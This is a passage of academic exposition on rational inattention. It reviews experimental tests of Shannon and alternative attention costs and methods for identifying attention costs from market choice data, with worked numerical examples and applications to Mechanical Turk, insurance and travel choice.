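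*Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) uses subjects' choices at 5 points to predict their choices at 95, the widest gap in rewards. 44% of subjects responded to the higher reward significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost implies, and 19% significantly faster. The 19% is large enough to suggest that changing λ's functional form in one direction will not fit every subject.

The same choices also put bounds on the cost of the extra attention. If every subject satisfied NIAC, the attention they paid at 95 points cost them on average between 2.7 and 5.2 points more than the attention they paid at 5. Since each question had a 1 in 200 chance of counting, that is between half a cent and one cent per screen.

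Caplin and Dean had already reported this weak response to rewards in 2013, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, and proposed a more flexible attention cost to match it. In their 2014 paper, they found that subjects in simple tasks do adjust their attention. Neither result is independent confirmation, because Dean and Neligh's article reports similar experiments and incorporates the overlapping parts of the earlier papers.

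Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, reanalyzed the individual data using a cost from the family that Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto proposed. In this family, accuracy responds less strongly to the reward as the parameter α rises, and α = −1 gives the Shannon cost. Ui let the scale of the cost differ between subjects but kept α the same for everyone, and estimated α at about 3. When the scale is set to match 71% accuracy at 40 points, α = 3 implies 80% at 95 points, compared with 75% in the data and 89% under the Shannon cost. At 5 points, α = 3 implies only 54%, which fits hardly better than the Shannon cost. A single scale cannot reproduce the high average accuracy at this low reward, which comes partly from subjects who were accurate whatever the reward.

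### Other perceptual tasks

Two other groups varied the reward in different tasks. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* reports an experiment in which Caplin and colleagues asked people which of five shapes appeared most often on a screen, with six rewards and four levels of difficulty. Dewan and Neligh (2020) had subjects count dots without time pressure and, in a second task, judge the size of an angle. They varied the reward in points and offered prizes of $10 and $20.

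In their work on the NIS test for fixed capacity, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed these data along with Dean and Neligh's. The reanalysis included a task, from the published article, in which subjects judged how many equations were correct. The last column of the table compares what subjects earned at one reward level with what they would have earned at that level if they had attended as they did at another, and shows the worst case.

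| Task | Rewards | Pooled accuracy never falls (NIAC) | Fixed capacity rejected | Lowest share of attainable payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue balls | 4 | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Correct equations | 2 | Yes | No | 98% |
| Most frequent shape | 6 | No | Yes | 91% |
| Number of dots | 4 | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| Size of an angle | 4 | No | No | 96% |

Rewards made the most difference in counting dots. At the worst reward, subjects earned only two-thirds of what they would have earned by paying attention as they did at another reward. Higher rewards often didn't improve performance with angles. People may soon see an angle as well as they ever will, or more effort may help but nobody thinks it worthwhile at these stakes. It is harder to draw a conclusion from the equations, because subjects were already right more than 80% of the time at the low reward.

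The point estimates violate NIAC in two cases. With six reward levels, one small reversal between neighbouring levels is enough to cause a violation, so these two cases do not show that any person's attention was inconsistent with costly attention. The data from the shape task still reject fixed capacity at every level of difficulty.

### Changing the prior

Dean and Neligh's third experiment held the reward at $10 and varied the prior, setting the probability of state 1 at 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Fifty-four subjects had to distinguish 47 red balls from 53. They did use the prior, although psychologists have often found that people neglect such base rates. No subjects significantly violated NIAS when the prior was 50%, 2% did at 60% and at 75%, and 11% did at 85%.

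| Prior probability of state 1 | Accuracy without looking | Accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 60% | 60% | 78% |
| 75% | 75% | 83% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |

At the last prior, subjects as a group did no better than they would have by always naming state 1. They still named state 2 in about half of the rounds in which it was true, but they also named it wrongly often enough to cancel the gain.

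The second question was whether revealed posteriors stay the same when the prior changes, as they should under any uniformly posterior-separable cost. Each subject's choices under the even prior show how sure the subject needs to be before naming a state. If the new prior exceeds that level, the subject should stop looking and always name state 1. Among subjects whose revealed posterior was significantly below the new prior, 33%, 46% and 41% did so at priors of 60%, 75% and 85%. Among those whose revealed posterior was significantly above it, who should have kept looking, only 3%, 10% and 14% stopped.

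So the prediction is right about the direction but fails for more than half of the subjects it applies to. The test is severe, though, because a single choice of the other option in 50 rounds counts as a failure, and an unusually easy screen could lead a subject to make that choice. For subjects who should have kept looking, Dean and Neligh compared posteriors before and after the change. Only one of six comparisons showed a difference significant at the 10% level, but the groups were small, with eight subjects at the 85% prior.

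### Similar and dissimilar states

The fourth experiment tested whether accuracy depends on how similar the states look. Each of 23 subjects earned $10 for correctly saying whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. The number of possible states ranged from 8 to 20, and in the widest version the screen could have 41 to 60 red balls. All states with more than 50 red balls pay the same, as do all states with 50 or fewer, so under the Shannon cost subjects should be equally accurate in every state within each group.

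Accuracy instead rose by 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from 50, far too large an effect to be due to chance. At that rate, accuracy would be about 29 points higher on a screen with 60 red balls than on one with 51. Dean and Neligh mention that an earlier version of Dewan and Neligh's study found similar failures in another perceptual task.

The failure seems to depend on what subjects look at. Dean and Neligh (2017), a still earlier draft, also included a letter-recognition task, where the Shannon prediction was a reasonable approximation. Unlike letters, numbers of balls have an obvious scale on which some are closer together than others. The Shannon cost might therefore be less misleading in a study of choices among unrelated products than in a study of prices or interest rates.

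### Which costs fit, and for whom

Dean and Neligh fitted three alternatives to the pooled data. The first adds Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhoods, with one neighbourhood for all the states and one for each adjacent pair. The second also raises mutual information to a power, and the third replaces entropy with generalised entropy, which includes ordinary entropy as a special case. The next table shows the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The figures come from Dean, who revised some of the joint estimates.

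| Attention cost | Reward experiment | Similarity experiment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 722 |
| Neighbourhoods and a power | 41 | 315 | 423 |
| Neighbourhoods and generalised entropy | 42 | 315 | 397 |

In the reward experiment, which has only two states, neighbourhoods make no difference, but a cost that starts low and rises steeply helps. The estimated power is 4.2, so the first bit of information adds almost nothing to the cost and each further bit adds much more. The two flexible costs capture this equally well. In the similarity experiment, the improvement comes from neighbourhoods. The best cost for both experiments has both features, as the published article also concludes.

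These fits use pooled choices, so some of the apparent steepness may come from combining different people. Results are more mixed when each subject is fitted separately. The percentages below, from Dean and Neligh, are the shares of subjects whom each cost describes best by the same criterion. The comparison also includes a model of someone who pays no attention and picks the best option on the prior alone.

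| Experiment | Shannon | Neighbourhoods | With a power | With generalised entropy | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added option | 36% | same as Shannon | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Reward | 29% | same as Shannon | 19% | 23% | 29% |
| Prior | 35% | same as Shannon | 43% | 10% | 13% |
| Similarity | 17% | 43% | 26% | 4% | 9% |

The Shannon cost best describes about a third of subjects in the first three experiments. No alternative best describes a majority of subjects in any experiment. In the experiment that varies the prior, the power cost best describes the most subjects, and it is the only one of these costs that allows posteriors to change with the prior.

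People differ at least as much in how costly they find attention as in the shape of the cost. An average λ describes none of the three groups in the reward experiment. Some subjects were close to 50% accurate whether the reward was 5 or 95 points, others were close to 100% accurate at both, and a third group worked harder when the reward was higher.

### Whether a cost carries over to another task

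An estimate of attention costs is most useful if it predicts behavior in tasks other than the one used to estimate it. Dean and Neligh's experiments offer an indirect check. With payoffs in dollars, the pooled Shannon estimate of λ is 28.8 in the reward experiment and 7.4 in the similarity experiment, although both show red and blue balls on the same kind of screen. For a $10 reward in the similarity experiment, the first estimate implies 59% accuracy, while the second implies 79%.

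The two experiments had different participants, and the comparison assumes a dollar is worth the same whether the prize is $10 or $40. But much of the gap arises because most screens in the similarity experiment were easier to judge than 49 against 51. A cost function with neighbourhoods can allow for this difference in difficulty, which is why it improves the joint fit so much.

The parameters that govern curvature also carry over poorly between experiments. The estimated power is 4.2 in the reward experiment, 0.9 in the similarity experiment and 2.0 in Dean's revised joint estimate. The 0.9 estimate means little because the reward never changed in the similarity experiment, so the data contain almost no information about how attention responds to it. Dewan and Neligh's two tasks reveal a more serious problem for measuring a person's attention cost once and reusing it. Rewards changed accuracy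 a great deal in the dots task and hardly at all in the angles task, so a cost curve estimated from one would mispredict the other.

A direct test would be to estimate each person's attention cost in one task and use it to predict that person's choices in another. Neither Dean and Neligh nor Ui does this. Until someone does, an estimated cost is safest to use for tasks similar to the one that produced it.

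### Optimal attention or the wrong cost function

All of the Shannon cost's failures are consistent with optimal attention. A person who tells 60 balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50, and who barely tries harder for a larger reward, may still be weighing benefit against cost optimally, but with a different cost. Defenders of the theory can point out that the choices of most people in the reward experiment fit some attention cost.

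That defence is weaker than the 81% suggests. Someone who presses the same button on every screen is 50% accurate at every reward, and so passes both NIAS and NIAC. The model with no attention best described 29% of those subjects. Dean and Neligh themselves call the test undemanding.

More flexible models of attention costs also predict less. Suppose an analyst has seen 71% accuracy at 40 points and wants to predict accuracy at 95. If any attention cost is allowed, it could be anywhere between 71% and 100%. The Shannon cost predicts 89%, which is wrong. Ui's cost with α = 3 predicts 80%, which is closer, but α was estimated from the same data it is being used to predict. If the prior changes, the general theory makes no prediction about attention, because it lets the cost of every information structure depend on the prior. The power cost and generalised entropy fit the reward data equally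 well but give different predictions for a new prior.

Some evidence bears on whether people allocate attention optimally, whatever their cost function. Suppose a tool raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80% at every reward between 10 and 20. If the person allocates attention optimally, the tool should become worth exactly 1 more when the reward rises from 10 to 20, because under any attention cost the value of a task grows with the reward at a rate equal to accuracy. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) measured what people would pay for this kind of help. In one case, the help was an easier version of a task with equations in an image. Willingness to pay rose with the reward in all the experiments, but always by less than optimal attention implies.

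No change to the cost function fixes this. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people are unsure of their own attention costs or systematically misjudge them, and found that experience and feedback do not necessarily correct this. This is a problem for any attempt to recover attention costs from what people will pay for a menu.

Outside the laboratory, how well people allocate attention seems to depend on their skill. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer, a better move, with its cost, less time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two at the margin. Weak players thought for too long, and players also departed from the optimum when they had less time on the clock. An analyst who assumed that the weak players were optimising would equate the cost of their last seconds of thought with the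 small benefit of those seconds, and so underestimate the cost.

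## Recovering utility and attention cost together from market data

An experimenter sets the payoffs, announces the prior and knows the state, but an economist studying a real market usually knows none of these. Suppose employers on a website offer small tasks, such as transcribing an interview. The economist sees the wage, the description of the task and the share of viewers who accept it. Whether the task is worth doing depends on how hard a particular worker would find it. The economist never observes this difficulty, and the worker has to think about the task to learn it.

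If few workers accept the task, the wage may be too low for most of them, or they may not have bothered to work out whether the task suits them. We can't tell which from one set of choice probabilities, because for any one prior, rational inattention can reproduce the choices of any additive random utility model (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, *Discrete choice and rational inattention*, 2020).

Economists therefore look at how choices respond to payoff shifters and cost shifters. Here the wage can be the payoff shifter and the wording of the description can be the cost shifter, because a clear description makes it easier for a worker to judge how hard the task would be but does not make the task itself easier.

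### How attention costs change the response to wages

Suppose half the workers find a task easy and would do it for $3, while the other half find it hard and would need $5. If workers can tell without effort which group they belong to, then at any wage between $3 and $5, half of them accept.

Now suppose the workers have a Shannon cost with λ = $1. At a wage of $4.50, a worker who accepts without thinking gains 50 cents on average. Thinking would sometimes save her from a bad task, but not often enough to be worth the effort, so everyone accepts. At $3.50, everyone declines for the same reason. Workers think about the task only when the wage is close to $4.

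| λ | Nobody accepts below | Everybody accepts above | Share accepting at $4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $5.00 | 50% |
| $0.50 | $3.34 | $4.66 | 58% |
| $1 | $3.57 | $4.43 | 69% |

The share of workers who accept at a single wage is not enough to identify the attention cost λ. A higher λ makes workers more likely to accept at $4.20 but less likely to accept at $3.80, where the share accepting falls from 50% to 31%. Kristensen and Zhu show that the direction of this effect is ambiguous in general. But with two options, a higher λ always narrows the range of wages at which some workers accept and others decline.

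### The switch point

In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, the economist Hanqi Wang turns this narrowing into a measure of the attention cost. Declining a task is worth 0, and accepting it is worth

α + δz + Ω

where z is the wage, δ is the value of an extra dollar, and Ω is the worker's taste for the task. Ω is the state. It differs from worker to worker, and a worker initially knows only its distribution. The unit cost of information, λ, depends on the description.

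Write q(z) for the share of workers who accept at wage z, given a description, and ℓ(q) for its log odds, log[q/(1 − q)]. By the Matějka–McKay formula, a worker with taste Ω accepts with log odds

ℓ(q(z)) + (α + δz + Ω)/λ

A worker with these log odds behaves as if she drew a random number ε from the standard logistic distribution and accepted whenever ε was no larger than this expression. Multiplying by λ and rearranging, she accepts when

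α + δz + λℓ(q(z)) ≥ −Ω + λε

The left side rises with the wage and the right side does not depend on it, so each combination of Ω and ε has exactly one wage at which the two sides are equal. Wang calls this wage the switch point, S. The worker accepts at any wage above S, so the share of workers who accept at wage z equals the share whose switch point is at or below z. The curve relating acceptance to the wage is therefore the distribution function of S.

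A switch point is a way to interpret the acceptance curve. It resembles a reservation wage, the lowest wage a worker would accept, but workers need not have such a number in mind, because in the model they choose how much to learn separately at each wage. An analyst who knows the whole curve can compute the mean and variance of S without observing anyone's tastes.

### From switch points to payoffs and costs

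At the switch point, the two sides are equal:

α + δS + λℓ(q(S)) = −Ω + λε

Since q is the distribution function of S, the number q(S) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its log odds therefore have the same logistic distribution as ε, with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 3.29. Wang sets the mean of Ω to 0 and its variance to 1, which fixes the level and scale of payoffs. Let V be the variance of S, and C the covariance between S and ℓ(q(S)). Taking variances of both sides gives

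δ²V + 2δλC + 3.29λ² = 1 + 3.29λ²

The terms in λ² cancel, leaving

δ²V + 2δλC = 1

If attention is free, V equals 1/δ². Costly attention makes V smaller because C is positive. In the example with wages of $3 and $5, δ is 1, so V is 1 when attention is free. When λ is $1, V falls to 0.074 and C is 0.463, and 0.074 + 2 × 0.463 again equals 1.

The analyst can now recover the unknowns in turn. Suppose that, across all descriptions, the largest variance of the switch point is 4. If attention is free for tasks with that description, δ = 1/√4 = 0.5, so an extra dollar is worth half a standard deviation of taste. Taking means instead of variances shows that the average switch point is −α/δ. If it is $6, α is −3. For another description, V is 2 and C is 2.5. Then

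λ = (1 − δ²V)/(2δC) = (1 − 0.25 × 2)/(2 × 0.5 × 2.5) = 0.2

The choices still do not determine the scale of utility, so the unit is, by convention, one standard deviation of taste. But dividing λ by δ converts the attention cost into money, here 40 cents per unit of information. The wage makes this conversion possible, as known rewards do in the laboratory.

The analyst recovers the distribution of tastes last. Once α, δ and λ are known, the acceptance curve gives the distribution of −Ω + λε, which is the distribution of tastes with the sign reversed and logistic noise of known size added. A standard procedure called deconvolution removes the noise, much as software can sharpen a photograph when the amount of blur is known. But small errors in the noisy distribution can become large errors in the recovered one.

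Wang extends the argument to several tasks. If the wages for all but one task are low enough, workers ignore those tasks and choose between the remaining task and doing nothing, so the formulas for two options apply. The probability of declining every task then shows how tastes for different tasks are related, such as whether workers who like transcription also tend to like data entry.

### Why the assumptions matter

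Each description adds one equation and one unknown, λ. Since δ is also unknown, there is always one more unknown than there are equations. Wang supplies the missing equation by assuming that the attention cost is zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, for some descriptions.

If even the clearest description takes some effort to assess, every estimate is off. Suppose the true δ is 0.5 and the largest variance in the data is 3 instead of 4. The analyst would then estimate δ as 0.58. For the description with V = 2 and C = 2.5, the estimate of λ would be 0.12 instead of 0.2, and the estimated cost of attention would be 20 cents instead of 40. The method understates attention costs in this case because it measures them relative to the lowest cost in the data.

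Workers must also have correct priors. In the model, q is both the acceptance share that the analyst observes and the average acceptance probability that workers use in deciding how to respond to what they learn. The two are equal only if workers know the true distribution of tastes. Suppose that 70% of workers would find the $3-or-$5 task easy, but every worker believes the odds are even. With λ = $1 and a wage of $4, 59% accept, whereas 93% would if they knew the true odds. An analyst who assumed correct priors could mistake the workers' pessimism for dislike of the task.

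The wage and the description must be unrelated to tastes. If employers pay more for tedious tasks, workers will seem to care less about money than they do. The description must also leave the known payoff unchanged. This condition fails if workers take a precise description as a sign that the employer pays promptly, because the description then makes the task more attractive as well as easier to judge.

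The wage must also vary enough. Where attention is costly, Wang needs only a range of wages at which some workers accept and others decline. The model implies that the acceptance curve is so smooth that any stretch of it, if known exactly, determines the rest. With a finite sample, the analyst is extrapolating beyond the observed wages. Where attention is free, the observed wages have to cover all workers' reservation wages.

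Finally, the derivation depends on the Shannon cost, which produces the logistic noise. In Dean and Neligh's experiments, accuracy rose much more slowly with the reward than this cost predicts. If workers judge tasks in the same way, the λ estimated at one range of wages may not apply at another. Wang restricts the form of the attention cost, though not the distribution of tastes or the relation between descriptions and λ.

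### An application to Amazon Mechanical Turk

Wang applies the model to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, using 137 postings from the summer of 2017. The postings form 35 groups, each containing postings from one employer that have matching task descriptions but different rewards. Comparing postings within a group reduces the risk that better-paid tasks are less pleasant.

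The cost shifter is whether the posting specifies what workers have to do and how much of it. For example, "Find the agent's email address; inspect up to three search results" specifies both, while "Complete a survey" specifies neither.

| Description specifies | Postings | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workload | 29 | 0.0033 |
| Task only | 83 | 0.0164 |
| Workload only | 9 | 0.0079 |
| Neither | 16 | 0.0134 |

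The estimated cost is lowest when the description specifies both, as expected. But with only four categories, the identification theorem requires one of them to have a cost of exactly zero. Wang does not impose this, and the lowest estimate is only close to zero.

The estimated model can predict what would happen if the cost of attention fell. The elasticity in the next table is the log change in the acceptance share when all rewards double, divided by log 2.

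| Attention cost | Share accepting at original reward | Share accepting at doubled reward | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 3.20% | 0.287 |
| Halved | 8.90% | 9.32% | 0.068 |
| Zero (full information) | 12.87% | 13.21% | 0.037 |

Lower attention costs make workers more willing to accept tasks and less responsive to pay. At the estimated costs, most workers pass over tasks that would suit them. At lower costs, they recognise these tasks and accept them at the original reward, so a higher reward changes fewer decisions. Acceptance need not rise in every market, because learning can also reveal that a task is unsuitable. Where most people accept by default, lower attention costs could reduce the acceptance share.

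These predictions are very imprecise. The estimated gap in elasticity between the current costs and full information is 0.250, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.504 to 1.627. The predicted rise in acceptance under full information is 10.3 percentage points, with an interval from −4.4 to 14.9. For postings that specify both task and workload, the interval for λ runs from 0 to 8, and its upper end is more than two thousand times the estimate. The data therefore do not establish that clear descriptions reduce attention costs, or that lower attention costs would make workers less responsive to pay. The intervals are much narrower in a larger simulated sample, which suggests that the method could give useful answers with more data if the model is right.

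The data record how many tasks workers took, but not how many workers saw each posting, so the acceptance shares themselves depend on a guess. Wang assumes that over three hours the number of viewers was twenty times the number of tasks initially on offer. If twice as many workers had seen the postings, every share would be half as large.

The results also depend on how the analyst models tastes. Wang's main estimates approximate the distribution of tastes with a 41-bin histogram. When Wang instead assumes a Cardell distribution, which has a convenient formula for choice probabilities, the same postings yield an estimated attention cost of zero in all four categories and an elasticity of 0.195. The histogram reduces the measure of misfit by about 70%, but this is not a formal test, and the histogram is far more flexible.

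### When the analyst later observes what people had to learn

Sometimes data recorded after a choice reveal the state. A person choosing an insurance plan knows the premium but has to work out what she is likely to spend on medicines. An economist who can see her later bills may have a good measure of what she was trying to work out. Kristensen and Zhu show that with data of this kind, recovering utility and attention costs does not require any attention cost to be near zero.

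The model divides the payoff of each option into a known part and an uncertain part. The analyst observes variables that affect each part and variables that affect the attention cost. For example, the premium affects the known part, and the medicines a person turned out to need affect the uncertain part.

Consider people who face the same premiums and have the same prior and the same λ. They also have the same average choice probabilities in the Matějka–McKay formula, because these depend only on what people know before learning anything. So if the uncertain payoff of a plan turns out to be v for some of them and v′ for others, the averages cancel when we compare the two groups:

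λ = (v − v′)/(ℓ(v) − ℓ(v′))

where ℓ(v) is the log odds of choosing the plan over going uninsured when its uncertain payoff is v. For example, suppose the plan would save one group $200 more than another, and that, among those who choose either this plan or no insurance, the share choosing the plan is 73% in the first group and 50% in the second. The log odds differ by 1, so λ is $200 per unit of information.

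This works even if people's priors are wrong. If everyone overestimates how much the plan will save them, more people in both groups will choose it, but the difference in log odds will stay the same. In Wang's model, by contrast, the analyst never sees the state, and so has to assume that people's priors are correct.

Often the uncertain part is not measured in dollars, and the analyst does not know how much people value it. For this case, Kristensen and Zhu use a symmetry in the model. If the uncertain payoff of plan A rises slightly, plan B loses as much share as A would lose from an equal rise in B's payoff. So if covering one more medicine in plan A lowers plan B's share by two percentage points, while adding one more nearby pharmacy to plan B lowers plan A's share by one point, the medicine must be worth twice as much as the pharmacy. The method requires at least three options, counting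 buying nothing, and again recovers payoffs only up to a choice of scale and level.

Recovering the value of what people already know is harder, because a premium changes both what the plan is worth and how much people find it worthwhile to learn. The second effect depends on the prior. The analyst can solve the model for the known payoff if the prior is known, whether or not it is correct. Otherwise, Kristensen and Zhu have to assume that most of the interactions between the variables in the known payoff are known in advance, and fix a scale for each option separately. They consider this a very weak result. Once the payoffs and attention costs are known, however, the analyst can recover the prior, and so learn from people's choices what they mistakenly believed.

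All this assumes that people with the same observed characteristics have the same tastes and attention costs. In practice, they differ in both. The next table shows how much can still be identified when they do.

| | People differ only in observed ways | People also differ in unobserved ways |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what people must learn | Recoverable with any prior | Recoverable with any prior |
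| Unit cost of information | Recoverable with any prior | Partly, if the analyst already knows some of how it varies |
| Value of what people already know | Recoverable if the prior is known; otherwise only under strong restrictions | Under restrictions, if people's priors are known or close to the truth |
| Prior | Recoverable once the payoffs and the unit cost are | No result without very strong restrictions |

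The result in the first row still holds because averaging over different people preserves the symmetry between options. Unobserved differences can even help, because the formulas are informative only about options that people sometimes choose, and someone with unusual tastes may consider an option that everyone else ignores. The prior is the hardest to recover. Kristensen and Zhu end their analysis on what they call a "somewhat sad note", because once people differ in ways the analyst cannot see, a mistaken belief and an unusual taste can lead to the same choices.

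Kristensen and Zhu also assume that the analyst knows which variables people know at the start, which they have to learn, and which affect only the attention cost. An applied economist would have to defend this assumption case by case. An economist who assumed that everyone knows the premium, when some people never look at it, would be applying the formulas to the wrong variables. Kristensen and Zhu present no application, so we don't yet know how precise their approach would be with real data.

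### Insurance, promotions and travel

Earlier applications got usable estimates by assuming specific formulas for tastes, priors or attention costs. *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice* (Brown and Jeon, 2024) studies how people choose insurance plans. A 2019 draft, *Endogenous Information Acquisition and Insurance Choice*, uses data on prescription drug insurance. A buyer knows each plan's premium at the start but must research her expected out-of-pocket costs, which the economists can observe.

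In the model in Brown and Jeon's supplement, a dollar of premium and a dollar of out-of-pocket cost have the same effect on utility. A fully informed buyer would therefore respond equally to both, while a buyer who does no research would respond only to premiums. If people choose plans with low premiums and high out-of-pocket costs, this restriction means that the model explains their choices by the cost of research. In a standard demand model, the same choices might imply that people care less about out-of-pocket costs than about premiums.

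Brown and Jeon find evidence that people acquire more information when an uninformed choice would have larger consequences, as rational inattention predicts. Their estimates also imply that offering fewer plans can make buyers better off, partly because buyers choose better among the plans that remain. In a model where buyers know every plan's value, removing plans at unchanged prices could never help them.

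Brown and Jeon's insurance model uses the same Cardell distribution that gave Wang an estimate of zero attention costs on Mechanical Turk. Wang's result does not carry over directly, because Brown and Jeon observe the out-of-pocket costs that buyers were trying to learn, and Wang has no comparable data. But the distribution still restricts how tastes can vary, so it would be worth checking whether the welfare gain holds under a more flexible distribution.

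Joo (2023), in *Rational inattention as an empirical framework for discrete choice and consumer-welfare evaluation*, uses retail promotions, which can tell shoppers about a detergent but do not make it clean any better. If shoppers already knew everything about the products, such a promotion would not change what they bought, so its effect on sales tests for full information. The test fails if shoppers enjoy the promotion for its own sake or take it as a sign of quality that the model leaves out.

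Joo's method first estimates shoppers' average choice probabilities and then constructs a prior that would make these probabilities optimal, rather than specifying shoppers' initial beliefs in advance. Csaba (2018), in *Attentional Complements*, points out that the method cannot accommodate shoppers who ignore some products altogether.

Liao (2024), in *Identification of a rational inattention discrete choice model*, considers a different kind of uncertainty, in which consumers know their own tastes but not a product feature that affects everyone in the market, such as quality. The economist does not observe this feature either. As Wang explains, Liao assumes that the distribution of private tastes is known and uses changes in the set of available products to test whether consumers have full information. Costly attention can explain patterns that a full-information model cannot, such as the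 laboratory finding that adding a new option made people choose an existing one more often.

In a separate working paper, *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model with Bayesian Persuasion*, Liao adds a sender who chooses what information to release to influence the audience. Liao applies the model to Fox News in the 2000 US presidential election, using outcomes for whole markets instead of individual voters. Liao's welfare analysis implies that persuasion had no influence on voters with a high-school education.

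Csaba studies how attention affects the way people substitute between options. Suppose a traveller chooses between a bus, a train and a flight, without knowing how heavy the traffic is or whether a cheap flight is available. If the city opens a bus lane, the bus improves and she no longer needs to check the traffic. She may look at flights instead, and so find a cheap one more often. Improving the bus can then raise the number of people who fly, even though nobody wants to take both. Csaba calls such options attentional complements. A standard model of substitutes that leaves out attention would predict that every rival to the bus loses passengers.

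To estimate the model, Csaba assumes that the analyst and the traveller start with the same information. Demographic variables therefore shift the prior probability that a person has each type of taste, while the options' attributes shift their payoffs to each type. The model may predict a probability of zero for some options, so Csaba avoids the usual maximum-likelihood method, which breaks down if anyone chooses such an option.

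Csaba finds that models without attention costs underestimate elasticities on a standard dataset of travel choices. Models with and without these costs can fit the observed choices about equally well but make quite different predictions about a new policy. Wang also estimates a higher elasticity with positive attention costs (0.287) than with zero attention costs (0.195), but the confidence intervals are too wide to confirm Csaba's finding. A good fit to existing choices is therefore a poor reason to ignore attention when predicting the effect of a new bus lane or a higher wage.

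Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information*, drop all these assumptions about learning and allow people to have any information, with rational inattention as a special case. They still assume formulas for payoffs and priors, but they recover a range of parameter values instead of a single one, along with bounds on what people would do under a new policy. They do not estimate an attention cost, because they do not assume that people chose what to learn.

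## Telling inattention from varied tastes and wrong beliefs

Two roads lead to the same office. Each is faster on half of all days, the time saved is worth 10 to any driver, and drivers take the faster road 88% of the time. Costly attention explains this if drivers have a Shannon cost with λ = 5, but other explanations fit equally well:

- **Varied tastes.** Every driver knows the traffic, but on 12% of days a driver has a reason worth more than 10 to take the slower road, such as an errand.
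- **Fixed information.** Drivers hear a radio report that is right 88% of the time, and nothing they do can make it more or less accurate.
- **Unnoticed options.** 24% of drivers know only one of the roads, which is the slower one half the time. The rest know both and always take the faster.

An analyst can separate these explanations by changing how often road A is faster or how much time the faster road saves. Where the table gives two figures, the first is the share of drivers who choose correctly when A is faster, and the second is the share who do so when B is faster.

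| | A faster on 70% of days | A faster on 90% of days | Even odds, time saved worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attention | 96%, 70% | 100%, 0% | 98% |
| Varied tastes | 88%, 88% | 88%, 88% | 98% |
| Fixed information | 88%, 88% | 100%, 0% | 88% |
| Unnoticed options | 88%, 88% | 88%, 88% | 88% |

Each row is different only if nothing else changes. Drivers have to know the new odds, and higher stakes must not lead them to look for roads they had never heard of.

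### Why one prior cannot separate tastes from attention

Varied tastes and costly attention lead to exactly the same logit choices when the odds are even. A similar result holds for every additive random utility model, in which option i is worth v_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a taste that the analyst does not see. In *Discrete choice and rational inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo, de Palma and Shum prove that, for any such model and any one prior, some attention cost makes the model's choices optimal.

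Let W(v) be the average payoff of people who each take their best option. If v_i rises slightly, only the people who choose option i gain, so the slope of W in that direction is the probability of choosing i. W is also convex, which allows us to write it as

W(v) = max_q [Σ_i q_i v_i − W*(q)]

where q is a list of choice probabilities and W* is another convex function, called the conjugate of W. The list that solves this problem is the one the population actually produces. People with varied tastes therefore choose, as a group, like one person who picks the probabilities q and pays a penalty W*(q).

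Fosgerau and colleagues turn this penalty into an attention cost:

K = Σ_ω μ(ω) W*(P(·|ω)) − W*(P)

Here P(·|ω) lists the choice probabilities in state ω, and P lists their averages across states. The cost is zero if choices do not depend on the state. The form of the cost function K depends on the distribution of tastes. For the distribution that produces the logit, W*(q) is Σ q_i log q_i and K is mutual information.

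The two models predict the same choices but assign different payoffs to the options. In the random utility model, the payoff of option i includes an extra amount that depends on P(i), how often people choose that option on average. Under the Shannon cost this amount is λ log P(i), as in the earlier task where an ordinary logit overstated the value of one answer by 5.8.

One of their examples has five options, with payoffs that vary independently between 0 and 1. The first three options form one group and the last two another. Attention to one option makes the others in its group easier to assess, as a shopper who inspects the carrots learns how fresh the other vegetables are. All five options are equally good on average, but a person chooses each of the first three 22.1% of the time and each of the last two 16.9% of the time. To fit these choices, a random utility model has to make each of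 the first three worth 0.47 more than each of the last two, almost half the range of the true payoffs.

The extra amounts depend on average choice probabilities, so they change with the prior. When roadworks on B make road A faster on 70% of days, a random utility model can fit the drivers' new choices only if their taste for road A has grown by 5.8. An analyst who believes that the roadworks did not increase this taste can reject that explanation.

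The equivalence doesn't cover every attention cost. Fosgerau and colleagues give an example it leaves out, based on the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities, and leave open how to recognise such costs in data. Besides varied tastes, another rival explanation is additive perturbed utility, a model in which people directly choose the probability of each option, at a cost that depends on those probabilities. Bloedel and colleagues relate this model to the behaviour their attention costs predict.

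### When a new option helps an old one

Adding an option can also separate the two explanations. Matějka and McKay give a three-option example, which works with the following payoffs and λ = 5.

| | State 1 (prior 75%) | State 2 (prior 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Option 3 | 10 | −10 |

Suppose only options 1 and 2 are available. A person who takes option 2 without looking earns 5. Learning the state for certain would raise the average payoff to 6.25, but at an attention cost of 2.8. Learning less is not worthwhile either, so the person never takes option 1.

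With option 3 on the menu, someone who knew the state would earn 10 every time, while someone who didn't would still average 5, whether they took option 2 or option 3. Attention is now worthwhile, so the person spends 2.0 on it and averages 9.4 before subtracting that cost. In state 2, they take option 1 in 95% of cases, although they never took it before option 3 was added. They also take it by mistake 5% of the time in state 1.

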